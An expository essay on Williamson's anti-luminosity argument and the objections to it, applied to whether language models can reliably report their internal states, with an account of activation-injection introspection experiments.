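# Anti-luminosity arguments and whether a language model can reliably know its own internal states

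## Luminosity, access and the internal states of a language model

In epistemology, a condition is luminous if, whenever it holds for someone, that person is in a position to know that it holds. Pain is the standard example, because it is hard to see how someone could be in pain and have no way of telling. Timothy Williamson made the term well known by arguing that almost nothing is luminous, including pain. In *Cognitive homelessness*, Williamson (1996) described a constant temptation in philosophy to suppose that there is some realm in which nothing is hidden from us. Descartes thought that one's own mind was such a realm.

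People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether they are sure of an answer or how they reached it, and the models reply in the first person. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that such replies would be a powerful tool for assessing a model's behaviour and safety if they drew on real access to its workings. Without that access, there would be a limit to how far anyone could trust the replies.

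### Luminous conditions and accessible reasons

Williamson's definition uses two technical words. A case is a subject at a time in a possible world: one complete way things could be for someone at a moment. A condition, such as that one feels cold, either holds or fails to hold in each case. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, sets out the definition in these terms:

A condition C is luminous if and only if, in every case where C holds, the subject is in a position to know that C holds.

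The word "every" makes this a very strong claim. A single possible case in which someone feels cold but is not in a position to know it would show that feeling cold is not luminous, even if nobody has ever been in that case.

Being "in a position to know" something is weaker than knowing it. A man absorbed in a football match may not notice the ache in his knee, and so not know about it, although he would know as soon as he turned his mind to it. Being in a position to know is also stronger than being able to find out. Someone who could walk to the window can learn whether it is raining, but is not yet in a position to know. Duncan's *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home* quotes Williamson's explanation that no obstacle must block the path to knowing, and that a person who is in a position to know something, and has done what they are in a position to do to decide whether it is true, does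 know it. Merlo's *Privileged access without luminosity* adds that, strictly, the definition covers only cases in which the subject is in a position to wonder whether the condition holds, a qualification that matters for machines.

Most conditions are clearly not luminous. A person who is blind and paralysed may have hands without being in a position to know it. Wanting revenge is not luminous either, since people deceive themselves about their motives. The traditional candidates are narrower conditions, such as being in pain, feeling cold, or seeming to see a purple patch ahead. Berker lists some candidates unrelated to sensation, such as that two words mean the same to a person, or that it is rational for a person to believe something.

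Philosophers on both sides set aside trivial conditions, which hold in every case or in none. A condition that never holds is luminous by default, because there is no case in which it holds and goes unnoticed. A condition that always holds, such as that one exists, may well be luminous under a suitable description, but knowing that it holds doesn't help a subject tell which state they are in. Srinivasan (2013) notes in *Are We Luminous?* that Williamson leaves room for a few such "curiosities". Williamson's target is ordinary conditions that a person can gradually enter and leave, as when someone warms up too slowly to notice the change.

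Much of the interest in luminosity comes from a dispute about justification. Accessibilism, also called access internalism, is the view that a person can access by reflection every factor that determines whether they have justification for a belief. Reflection does not generally reveal a belief's causal history or the track record of the process that produced it, so on this view neither can determine whether the person has justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* names Roderick Chisholm and Laurence BonJour as champions of accessibilism.

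Accessibilism seems to need luminous facts. Suppose a woman's feeling cold justifies her belief that the heating has failed. If she could feel cold without being in a position to know it, her justification would rest on a fact she could not access by reflection, which accessibilism rules out. Smithies gives the general form of this reasoning in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*. If people are always in a position to know what their evidence is, and their mental states determine their evidence, then they must always be in a position to know which of those states they are in. This reasoning treats access as knowledge, as Richard Fumerton and others do, but an accessibilist who means something weaker by "access" may not need luminous facts.

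### From activations to an answer

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token's position, a layer computes a new vector from the current one and from those at earlier positions, and adds the result to what was there before:

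vector after the layer = vector before the layer + the layer's output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream because each layer adds to it and passes it on. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) runs most of its experiments on Gemma3-27B, a Google model whose residual stream is 5,376 numbers wide. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Its weights are a separate set of numbers that are fixed during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

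After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ the sum of exp(sⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here s is a token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. If a model has only two tokens to choose from, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1, the probability of "Yes" is about 73 percent at temperature 1 and about 62 percent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100 percent. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

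Because a model's output is sampled, the same activations can lead to "Yes" on one run and "No" on another. A model's report about itself may therefore mean either the answer it gave or the probability of that answer, and these are measured differently. Lindsey (2026), in the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used temperature 0 for the transcripts in its figures and temperature 1 for its statistics. Sampling also affects self-report because each token the model produces becomes part of its input. A model that has started to write about the sea can infer from its own words, as any other reader could, that its internal states somehow involve the sea.

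### What counts as an internal state

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, prefer "internal states" to "mental states" so that their definition of introspection does not imply consciousness. The neutral phrase is sensible but covers several different things.

A language model's internal state can mean a pattern of activations, such as the 5,376 numbers at one layer and one token. Few people care whether a model could recite these numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that even a very efficient shortcut to the value of a single neuron would not intuitively count as introspection, plausibly because the state is too low-level.

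More often, researchers mean the content that a pattern represents, such as bread or betrayal. Different patterns may represent the same content, and researchers need evidence that a given pattern represents any particular content. Lindsey concedes that the vectors in his experiments may have meanings for the model besides the intended ones. A model's report could then look wrong only because the experimenter's label is wrong.

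An internal state can also be a degree of confidence, meaning how strongly the model favours one answer over another. This is the closest counterpart to what philosophers call degree of belief, though the match is loose. The probability of the token "Yes" depends partly on wording, since a model that is quite certain may divide its probability among "Yes", "Correct" and "Indeed". If the model writes that it is 80 percent sure, that figure is a separate report and may not match the underlying probabilities.

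A language model's activations and confidence vary by degrees, and so does how strongly its activations represent a content. Williamson's argument against luminosity relies on the fact that feeling cold also varies by degrees.

### Injecting a state

Someone who asks a model what it is "thinking about" usually has nothing to check the answer against. Injection gets round this by putting a known state into the model and then asking. While the model processes a prompt, the researcher changes its activations at a chosen layer:

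new activation = old activation + strength × direction

To find the direction for a concept, the researcher records the model's activations on text about the concept and subtracts its activations on neutral text. This largely cancels out what the texts share, such as grammar and format, and leaves roughly the difference that the concept makes. For example, if a residual stream were only three numbers wide, with activations of (5, 2, 7) on text about bread and (5, 1, 3) on neutral text, the direction for bread would be (0, 1, 4). Injecting bread at strength 2 adds twice this direction, so an activation of (2, 6, 1) during a conversation about taxes would become (2, 8, 9).

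Methods for finding a concept's direction differ. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) instead used pairs of prompts, one asking the model to talk about a concept and the other to talk about anything, and extracted the main direction of difference across many pairs. As a check, it also added the direction for "cat" during generation. The model began to discuss cats unprompted, which is some evidence that the direction represents the concept it is labelled with.

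The same injection strength can mean different things in different studies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mostly uses a strength of 4, and its directions have an average length of 4,664, so a typical injection adds a vector about 18,700 long. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) scales every direction to length 1 and then multiplies it by the length of a typical activation in the model under test, so strength 4 adds a vector four times as long as a typical token's activation. This makes it easier to compare models by the smallest disturbance they can detect. *A Closer Look* also injects random directions, which disturb the activations without representing any known concept. A model might detect such a disturbance and have nothing correct to say about its content.

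In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported noticing an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. The order matters because once the model has written the word, it could infer the injection from its own text.

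The experimenter sets the strength of an injection as a number and can raise it from zero in very small steps, whereas no one can control a person's feeling of cold so finely. The method is artificial, however, because injections never occur in training, and as Lindsey acknowledges, it is unclear how these results carry over to the states that arise in ordinary use.

### Luminosity, privileged access and reliability

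Whether a subject can always know its own state is a separate question from whether it knows that state in a way outsiders cannot, and from whether its reports are usually right. An answer to one of these questions settles little about the other two.

Luminosity guarantees that someone in a state is in a position to know that they are in it, but it does not rule out false alarms. A man who is in a position to know that he is in pain whenever he is might still believe he is in pain when he is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) similarly distinguishes omniscience about one's mental states, where being in a state is enough for knowing that one is in it, from infallibility, where one cannot be mistaken in thinking that one is in it. In its example, Kate trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she does not.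 She fails to recognize an attitude she has and also attributes to herself one she lacks.

Privileged access concerns how a subject knows its own states, but philosophers use the phrase in more than one way. The encyclopedia includes both the special security of self-knowledge and a method open only to the subject, while the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) uses "privileged" only for the security and calls the exclusive method "peculiar". The method is more useful for language models. In this sense, a model has privileged access to a state if it can learn about the state in a way not open to an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs.

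Song and colleagues illustrate the point with a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the reading when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. The person will answer correctly about their own body, but anyone else in the room could have given the same answer. Song and colleagues' test for introspection in AI requires the model's process to yield information about its internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. They say explicitly that the model's process need not be perfect. Privileged access in this sense can exist without luminosity, so finding that a state is not luminous would be no reason to think that outsiders know it just as well.

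Reliability is how often reports are right, and it can differ between a model's "yes" and "no" answers. Suppose a model faces 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, and answers "yes" on 20 of the first group and none of the second. Every "yes" is correct, but only 100 of its 180 "no" answers are, or about 56 percent, which is barely better than a coin toss. Lindsey's best models behaved somewhat like this. Even high reliability would not show privileged access. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training data included that description, without inspecting its own architecture.

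An unreliable report does not by itself refute luminosity, because luminosity concerns what a subject is in a position to know, while experiments record what a model outputs. Lindsey describes trials in which a model denied detecting any injected thought and then mentioned the injected concept in the next sentence. He counts these trials as failures, but allows that one mechanism may have detected the injection while another, such as a trained tendency to refuse, masked the detection. A missed report therefore counts directly against a model's reliability, but it counts against luminosity only if the model was considering the question and no such masking kept its answer from reflecting its state.

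## Williamson's argument that almost nothing is luminous

Williamson's counterexample to luminosity involves a person who spends a whole morning attending to whether she feels cold. He first made this kind of general argument against luminosity in *Cognitive homelessness*, but his critics mostly discuss the version in chapter 4 of his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000).

The argument grew out of earlier work on things that people cannot tell apart. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, gives the example of a long row of rods in which nobody can distinguish neighbouring rods by eye from their length, but the first is easy to distinguish from the last. In a 1992 article, he used limits on what people can tell apart to argue that a person can know something without being in a position to know that they know it. He later noticed that the same reasoning works for a very wide range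 of conditions.

### The cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, and by noon she feels hot. She warms up so slowly that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, hard enough that whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Her confidence that she feels cold also falls gradually, and by noon she firmly believes that she doesn't.

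Now divide the morning into milliseconds, t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ at noon. If dawn is at six o'clock, there are 21.6 million steps. Srinivasan sets out four claims about them, which I give here in words:

1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at tᵢ, then she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, then she feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.
3. She feels cold at t₀.
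4. She does not feel cold at tₙ.

Luminosity alone implies only that she is in a position to know, but we can write "knows" in the first claim because she is paying close attention.

The four claims cannot all be true. She feels cold at t₀, so by luminosity she knows at t₀ that she feels cold. By the margin-for-error premise, she then feels cold at t₁. By luminosity again, she knows at t₁ that she feels cold, and so she feels cold at t₂. Each round of this reasoning extends the conclusion by one millisecond, so after n rounds it follows that she feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot.

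The third and fourth claims are part of the story, so we must give up either luminosity or the margin-for-error premise. Williamson gives up luminosity. On his view, there is at least one moment in the morning when the woman feels cold but is not in a position to know it, however hard she concentrates.

Williamson's argument doesn't require anyone to make up their mind in a millisecond. Berker, who rejects the argument for other reasons, shows that the example can easily be changed to have the same number of steps but more time between them. The person's feelings then change in tiny jumps with a pause after each, so she always has a constant feeling to judge.

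The argument applies to conditions other than feeling cold, as long as there is a series of cases that starts where the condition holds and ends where it doesn't, with steps too small for the subject to notice. Berker describes several such series. An agonizing pain subsides completely, a person's clear view of a computer blurs as their eyesight slowly worsens, and two words that mean the same to a speaker gradually change in meaning until they apply to different things. The application with the largest consequences is to rationality, because a rational belief can also become irrational by degrees. Many philosophers hold that rational people must always be in a position to know whether they are complying with the rules of rationality. Williamson argues that no interesting rule meets that requirement.

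### Why this is not the sorites paradox

Many readers suspect that the argument relies on a trick, because it resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. The puzzle's premise is that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applied enough times, this premise implies that a single grain is a heap. Almost all philosophers reject the premise, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

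Wolfgang Schwarz sets out two premises that would turn the cold morning into a sorites paradox. One is that if she feels cold at one step, she still feels cold at the next, and the other is that if she knows at one step that she feels cold, she still knows it at the next. Applied repeatedly from dawn, either premise would imply that she still feels cold at noon, without assuming luminosity. Both premises are false of anyone who warms up.

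The margin-for-error premise differs from both because it goes from knowledge at one step to truth at the next. Weatherson (2004) explains in *Luminous Margins* that "knows" appears only in the "if" part, so the instances do not form a chain. If she knows at t₀ that she feels cold, it follows that she feels cold at t₁, but not that she knows it. Inferring that she feels cold at t₂ also requires luminosity, the assumption that whenever she feels cold, she knows it.

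The margin-for-error premise can therefore be true at every step of a morning on which she warms up. Suppose that until 9:00 she knows she feels cold, and that she goes on feeling cold until 9:05. At every moment when she knows she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later, so the premise never fails. Only luminosity fails, because from 9:00 to 9:05 she feels cold without knowing it.

Weatherson also shows how the sorites is relevant. Luminosity and the margin-for-error premise together imply that if she feels cold at one step, she feels cold at the next, which is the first of Schwarz's two premises. Williamson's argument relies on this conditional being false, so at least one of luminosity and the margin-for-error premise must be false too.

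Wong (2008) nevertheless charges that the margin-for-error premise is a sorites premise in disguise. He derives it from two other premises. The first is that if she knows she feels cold, then she does feel cold. The second is that if she feels cold at one step, she feels cold at the next. Nobody disputes the first, but the second is the sorites premise, so Wong concludes that we should reject the margin-for-error premise. Srinivasan replies that the premise can be defended in other ways. Wong's derivation is a bad argument for it, but there may still be a good one. His derivation also leaves out safety, the requirement on knowledge that Williamson meant to support the premise.

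Berker takes from Williamson a test for whether an argument exploits vagueness, which is to replace the vague words with precise ones and see whether the premise is still plausible. The premise about heaps fails this test. If a heap is defined as at least 10,000 grains, then removing one grain can turn a heap into something that isn't one.

Srinivasan tests the margin-for-error premise with an example that has a precise boundary. Suppose that someone is in a certain condition if and only if she is experiencing at least 100 units of some feeling, and that she is experiencing exactly 100. Now suppose that the condition is feeling cold, and that the feeling falls to 99.99 units a millisecond later. If she could easily have judged herself to be cold at 99.99 units, it is hard to see how her judgement at 100 could be knowledge. Srinivasan calls this a liminal case and avoids the word "borderline",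 which suggests vagueness.

A sharp boundary also shortens the argument from 21.6 million steps to one. At the last moment when the woman feels cold, luminosity implies that she knows she feels cold, but the margin-for-error premise implies that she doesn't, because she no longer feels cold a millisecond later.

None of this proves the premise, which needs independent support. Many people find it plausible as soon as they hear it, but many find luminosity plausible too, so relying on intuition alone would make the argument, as Berker says, a mere battle of intuitions.

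### Belief safety

Williamson's support for the premise comes from the idea that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan states the simplest version roughly as follows, under the name belief safety:

A person knows that a condition holds only if, in every sufficiently similar case in which they believe that it holds, it does hold.

In her example, someone looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, but what they see is a film of rain on a screen that a prankster has put up outside. If the rain had just stopped, they would have believed the same thing and been wrong, so they don't know that it is raining. Berker gives the example of a man who decides out of pure pessimism that his lottery ticket has lost. Even if he is right, he doesn't know it, because the balls could easily have fallen differently and he would still have believed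 that the ticket had lost.

The margin-for-error premise would follow immediately from a stronger requirement, that a person knows a condition holds only if it holds in every similar case, whether or not she believes it does. The next millisecond is a similar case, so anyone who knew that she felt cold would have to feel cold then too. But this requirement is far too strong. Berker imagines someone looking at a green leaf on a nearby tree. The leaf could easily have been brown or already fallen, and the observer would have noticed. It would be absurd to deny that the observer knows they are seeing a green leaf.

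Belief safety avoids this result because it ignores cases in which the person does not have the belief, but this leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the exact millisecond she stops feeling cold. Then she has no false belief about it that morning, and nothing that actually happens makes her last true belief unsafe. The obvious fix is to add a premise that if she believes at one step that she feels cold, she still believes it at the next. But Berker points out that this is another sorites premise, since she believes it at dawn but not at noon.

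Srinivasan's solution is to look beyond what actually happens that morning. Perhaps the woman did stop believing at the right millisecond, but she could easily have gone on a little longer. A similar case need not be an actual one, just as the pessimist's winning ticket is not. Srinivasan therefore assumes only this:

If the woman believes at tᵢ that she feels cold, there is a sufficiently similar possible case in which she also believes this but feels exactly as she does at tᵢ₊₁.

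She bases this on a general claim about how creatures like us form beliefs. If someone believes something about herself in one condition, she has some disposition to believe the same thing in any very similar condition. Srinivasan gives the analogy of someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and comes to believe it holds a lot of marbles. Shown a jar of 999 in the same light and at the same distance, she would be disposed to believe the same of that jar, even if for some reason she didn't form the belief.

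The margin-for-error premise now follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the woman knows at tᵢ that she feels cold. Then she believes it.
2. So there is a similar case in which her feelings are exactly as they are at tᵢ₊₁ and she believes that she feels cold.
3. By belief safety, that belief is true, so in that case she feels cold.
4. Her feelings at tᵢ₊₁ are the same as in that case, so she feels cold at tᵢ₊₁ as well.

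No step assumes that her feelings, her beliefs or her knowledge actually carry over from one millisecond to the next.

Belief safety requires a belief to be true in similar cases, but Vogel (2010) thinks it only needs to not be false in them. The difference matters if, for part of the morning, it is neither true nor false that she feels cold. Vogel imagines an umpire who is right about every clear pitch but occasionally calls a ball when the pitch is too close to call even on replay. Vogel's intuition is that the umpire still knows in the clear cases. Srinivasan disagrees, citing another of Vogel's examples. An urn contains some red chips and some that are borderline red. You believe that the next chip drawn will be red, and it is perfectly red. Vogel agrees that you did not know this, although at worst your belief would have been neither true nor false. The dispute makes no difference where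 the boundary is sharp, as it is at 100 units.

Berker objects for a different reason to the assumption that there is always a similar case. Applied repeatedly, the assumption implies that someone could feel extremely hot and believe that she feels cold, and he doubts that such a person could exist. Srinivasan finds this easier to imagine. The person might have undergone prolonged psychological priming, or have a philosophical theory that makes her distrust her own inclinations. Many small differences would also add up to make her case very unlike the original one, so it would not undermine ordinary knowledge.

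Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, objects that this version of the argument itself relies on similarity carrying over from case to case. It seems to do so, for example, when it moves from the woman's disposition to a particular case. If she is disposed at tᵢ₊₁ to believe that she feels cold, there should be a case similar to tᵢ₊₁ in which she believes it. But safety at tᵢ concerns cases similar to tᵢ, and a case can be similar to tᵢ₊₁ without being similar to tᵢ. Srinivasan could instead assume directly that there is a case similar to tᵢ in which the woman believes she feels cold. That seems a modest assumption about human beings, but it is an additional one, and Vanrie argues that some natural repairs to the argument fail.

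The argument depends on which cases count as similar, and there is no independent measure of similarity. Cohen (2010) objects that this makes the argument circular, because judging that the next millisecond is similar enough to matter may already require judging that an error then would spoil knowledge now. Srinivasan concedes, as Williamson does, that the two judgements are closely connected, and she also concedes that a determined defender of luminosity can always deny the similarity. But the defender would then have to say that two moments a millisecond apart, with almost identical feelings, are not very similar, which is a strange claim.

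### Confidence safety

The argument from belief safety assumes that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold can each occur without the other. Some philosophers hold instead that the two necessarily occur together in someone who has considered the question carefully. If so, there is no similar case in which the woman wrongly believes that she feels cold. Williamson has a second defence of the premise that is meant to work even if these philosophers are right.

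Williamson's argument concerns confidence, meaning the degree to which a person relies on a claim when deciding what to do, rather than the odds at which they would bet on it. If the woman knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, then she is reasonably confident that she does, and her confidence has a reliable basis. A millisecond later she is almost as confident, on almost the same basis. If she no longer feels cold by then, she still has nearly all her earlier confidence, but it is now misplaced. Williamson concludes that her earlier confidence was not reliable enough for knowledge. This holds even if her confidence has meanwhile dropped just below the level needed for belief.

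Srinivasan spells out the requirement behind this reasoning, which she calls confidence safety:

If a person knows with some degree of confidence that a condition holds, then the condition also holds in every sufficiently similar case where their confidence in it is at most slightly lower.

To see how this differs from belief safety, suppose that belief requires at least 80 percent confidence. At one moment the woman feels cold and is exactly 80 percent confident that she does. A millisecond later she no longer feels cold, and her confidence is 79.99 percent. She has never falsely believed that she feels cold, so belief safety gives no reason to deny that she knew it at the first moment. Confidence safety does, because she was almost as confident a millisecond later, when it was false.

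Srinivasan uses the case of Mirra to illustrate why a near-belief matters. Mirra sees two rows of what look like barns in the distance, but only the front row is real. She needs 70 percent confidence to believe something, and she is 70 percent confident that the front row is a row of barns and 69 percent confident about the back row. She therefore believes only the truth, and does so reliably. Srinivasan still finds it "somewhat odd" to say that Mirra knows the front row is real, when she is nearly as sure about the fakes. The link between confidence and action helps explain why. Someone who is 69 percent confident of a falsehood has some tendency to act on it, and over several independent decisions that depended on it, we would expect her to do so in some of them.

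The derivation is the same as before, except that the claim about dispositions now concerns confidence. If a subject has a certain degree of confidence about herself in one condition, then in any very similar condition she has some disposition to have a similar degree of confidence. Suppose the woman knows at tᵢ that she feels cold. There is a similar case in which her feelings are exactly as they are at tᵢ₊₁ and her confidence is at most slightly lower. By confidence safety, she feels cold in that case, so she also feels cold at tᵢ₊₁. This is compatible with her believing that she feels cold exactly when she does, because the argument requires only that her confidence stay similar from one time to the next, and it can fall slightly each time.

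The weak point of this version is confidence safety. Berker accepts that the woman's confidence falls only slightly from one moment to the next, but he denies that knowledge requires confidence safety, because a subject whose confidence tracked her feelings perfectly could still violate it. Belief safety is supported by examples like the rain and the lottery ticket, where almost everyone agrees that the person does not know. The intuition about Mirra is much less firm, and Srinivasan's own wording reflects that.

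### Creatures like us

Both of Srinivasan's derivations combine a philosophical claim about knowledge with an empirical claim about the subject's dispositions. The empirical claim could be false of some creatures.

Srinivasan describes a creature whose confidence that she feels cold stays high for as long as she feels cold, then plunges at the exact point where she stops, both on this morning and in every similar case. She would never be almost as confident that she feels cold when she doesn't. Her beliefs would therefore satisfy both safety requirements, and feeling cold could be luminous for her. Srinivasan accepts that such creatures are possible but thinks it very implausible that we are among them, citing Berker's observation that physical systems rarely make such sudden jumps.

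Some defenders of luminosity seem to think a merely possible creature of this kind is enough to answer Williamson. Srinivasan replies that what matters is whether we are luminous, and that a creature quite unlike us has no bearing on that. In the abstract of her doctoral thesis, *The Fragile Estate* (2013), she calls the issue "largely an empirical one". To find out whether the argument applies to a given creature, we would have to examine how its judgements change, or could easily have changed, as its state crosses a boundary.

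This is also why Srinivasan prefers to speak of dispositions. Williamson speaks of our limited powers of discrimination, meaning that we cannot always tell two very similar feelings apart. Srinivasan thinks some of his statements of this idea sound like restatements of the argument's conclusion. She adds that telling two things apart is not the same as classifying them. A person may hear that French and German sound different without always being in a position to know that they are hearing French. In the same way, someone could detect every tiny change in her feelings and still not know which of them count as feeling cold, so finer discrimination would not by itself make feeling cold luminous.

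Even if almost no condition is luminous, we may often know our own states. When the woman is freezing at dawn, she feels cold in every similar case, so neither safety requirement prevents her from knowing that she feels cold. Srinivasan says that we still "get to know much of the time" what condition we are in. The problem arises near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold, and how far it extends depends on how much a subject's dispositions to judge carry over from one case to similar ones.

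Suppose that feeling cold means having at least 100 units of the feeling, and that the woman starts the morning at 200. Suppose also that whenever she judges that she feels cold, she could easily have made the same judgement with up to 3 units less. Then she can know that she feels cold only at 103 units or above. If nothing else prevents her from knowing, she knows it across 97 percent of the range in which she feels cold. Feeling cold is still not luminous for her, because below 103 units she can feel cold without being able to know it.

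## Defences of luminosity and the replies to them

Many of Williamson's critics agree with him that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is in some sense safe from error. But they reject his margin-for-error premise, which says that if the woman knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. They think no plausible safety requirement supports it. Other critics accept the premise for feeling cold and look for conditions to which the argument doesn't apply.

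### When the feeling is the belief

In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson grants that knowledge requires safety and that two moments a millisecond apart are similar, but he asks what has to be safe. If the content of the belief has to be safe, a person knows something only if it is true in every similar case, which directly implies the margin-for-error premise. But this requirement is too strong, as Berker's green leaf example shows.

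A safety test applied only to a belief's content is also too weak for arithmetic, a point Weatherson takes from Mark Sainsbury. Weatherson's character Mr Davis guesses correctly that 193 plus 245 is 438. The content is as safe as it could be, because the sum is 438 in every possible case, but a lucky guess is not knowledge. Weatherson explains this by applying the test to the belief itself, which he takes to be a part of Mr Davis's brain in a certain state. Mr Davis is bad at carrying hundreds, so the same part of his brain could easily have held the false belief that the answer is 338.

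Weatherson then gives the example of Mr Davis, who also feels cold one morning. A single state in his brain makes up both the feeling of cold and a belief that he feels cold, so the two stop together. At the last moment when he feels cold, his belief is safe because it cannot exist without the feeling that makes it true, even though its content is unsafe because it is false a millisecond later. Mr Davis can therefore know that he feels cold throughout the time he feels it. He may also make separate judgements about his feelings by something like introspection. Weatherson concedes that Williamson's argument may well show that these judgements fall short of knowledge near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold.

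Srinivasan's complaint about merely possible creatures does not count against Weatherson, because he does not claim that people are like Mr Davis. He calls it a wide-open question whether anyone has states like Mr Davis's, and concludes only that we might have some luminous states. He also thinks there are few candidates, and says that what remains of our cognitive home is perhaps "just a small apartment with some afternoon sun". He accepts Williamson's argument for states such as knowing where to buy the best Guinness, which is clearly not the same state as believing that one knows it.

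### Beliefs bound to feelings

The feeling and the belief do not have to be the same brain state for this kind of defence to work. Berker shows that a weaker link is enough to block the argument from belief safety:

Once a person has considered as carefully as she can whether she feels cold, she will not believe that she does unless it is true.

Philosophers call the link between a feeling and the belief that one has it constitutive if it is part of what it is to have the feeling or the belief, so that the match between them does not depend on a well-functioning inner sense. Feeling cold is luminous only if the link runs both ways, so that the woman feels cold whenever she believes she does and, after doing all she can, believes she feels cold whenever she does. Srinivasan's first derivation relies on a possible case in which the woman feels exactly as she will a millisecond later but still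 believes that she feels cold. If the link runs both ways, no such case is possible at the last moment when she feels cold, because a millisecond later she does not feel cold, and she cannot feel that way and believe that she is feeling cold. Srinivasan agrees that the derivation then fails.

Berker explains the appeal of the idea by comparing feelings with the weather. Suppose someone sits outdoors all morning judging whether the air is below a certain temperature. If she stopped believing that it was at the exact moment it reached that temperature, she would be lucky, because her sense of temperature is inexact and she could easily have gone on believing it. The same would be true of her beliefs about her feelings if she learned about them through a similar inner sense. But few defenders of luminosity think self-knowledge works like this. On their view, it is no accident that a person's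 careful beliefs about her feelings match the feelings.

Berker also discusses Ernest Sosa's imaginary subject, whose beliefs are perfectly coherent but wildly at odds with his experience. The subject believes that he has a splitting headache when he has none, and that he has a black lump of coal before him when his visual experience is of a white snowball. Berker thinks that no such being could exist, and that explaining why soon leads to talk of a constitutive connection. He admits that this falls well short of what the defence requires. Even if someone's beliefs about his experience cannot all be wrong, a careful person might still be wrong about a feeling just past the boundary, and Williamson needs only an error of that kind.

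Berker objects that Williamson begs the question by assuming there is no such link, since most people who believe in luminosity do so because they believe in some link of this kind. He does not claim to have established the link himself. Srinivasan thinks this reverses the order of explanation. In her view, philosophers often adopt constitutive accounts because they want to vindicate luminosity, so the existence of those accounts does not make luminosity more plausible. She allows that an account might earn support on other grounds, such as elegance, but its defender would have to show that it does. Neither side has settled the matter, and the argument from belief safety cannot settle it.

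Someone can also reject Williamson's argument without accepting that we always know how we feel. In *Anti-Luminosity: Four Unsuccessful Strategies*, Ramachandran (2009) argues that four strategies against luminosity that he finds in Williamson's discussion all fail. Yet in *Anti-luminosity* he also claims to have a simple refutation of the view that one always knows whether one feels cold. That view is stronger than the claim that feeling cold is luminous, because it also requires people to know that they don't feel cold whenever they don't.

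### The perfect tracker

Williamson intends his second defence, from confidence safety, to work even if feeling and belief always go together, because confidence safety also rules out nearly believing something false. Berker's main objection to this defence is the case of a subject who seems as reliable as anyone could be.

He measures feelings of cold in an invented unit, the freezon. The subject feels 50 freezons of cold at dawn and minus 50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in step with the feeling:

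confidence = (freezons + 50) ÷ 100

She is therefore certain at dawn that she feels cold, and has no confidence at noon that she does. Berker supposes that belief requires more than 80 percent confidence, which she has above 30 freezons, and that feeling cold also requires more than 30 freezons. At 30.01 freezons she feels cold, and believes that she does with 80.01 percent confidence. A moment later, at 29.99 freezons, she no longer feels cold or believes that she does, but she is still 79.99 percent confident that she does. According to confidence safety, she therefore did not know that she felt cold at 30.01 freezons.

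Berker finds this absurd, because her belief ends exactly where the coldness ends. Stewart Cohen asks what mistake she makes, since at the last cold moment she only just feels cold and only just believes it, which seems like the right response. Ramachandran called the verdict "daft, because one couldn't be any more reliable", but he did not endorse this objection because he thought the imagined subject was too different from the woman in Williamson's example. Srinivasan thinks this was a bad reason to give it up, because if confidence safety is a requirement on knowledge in general, it should hold for unusual subjects too.

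Her own answer is that Berker's subject is not perfectly reliable. She compares the subject with Henry, who likes to watch empty glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion of the glass that is full, and he believes it is at least half full whenever that confidence is at least 50 percent. His beliefs about this are therefore always correct. But when a glass is only a fifth full, which is obviously less than half, Henry is still 20 percent confident that it is at least half full, and when it is four-fifths full, he is only 80 percent confident. Berker's subject has the same fault, because at zero freezons, well below the boundary, she is still 50 percent confident that she feels cold.

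Henry shows that confidence that rises and falls with a quantity is not the ideal response when the question is whether the quantity has passed some point. He does not show that confidence safety is correct, and Berker had anticipated a reply of this kind. Suppose that the ideal subject is certain that she feels cold until the moment she stops, when her confidence drops straight to zero. Berker points out that knowledge surely doesn't require perfection. If her confidence instead falls very steeply but without a jump, there will always be a moment just after the boundary when she is almost as confident as she was just before it. By the standard of confidence safety, she therefore lacks knowledge at the boundary, however steeply her confidence falls. Berker says that insisting on a jump means demanding perfect reliability, which leads to skepticism.

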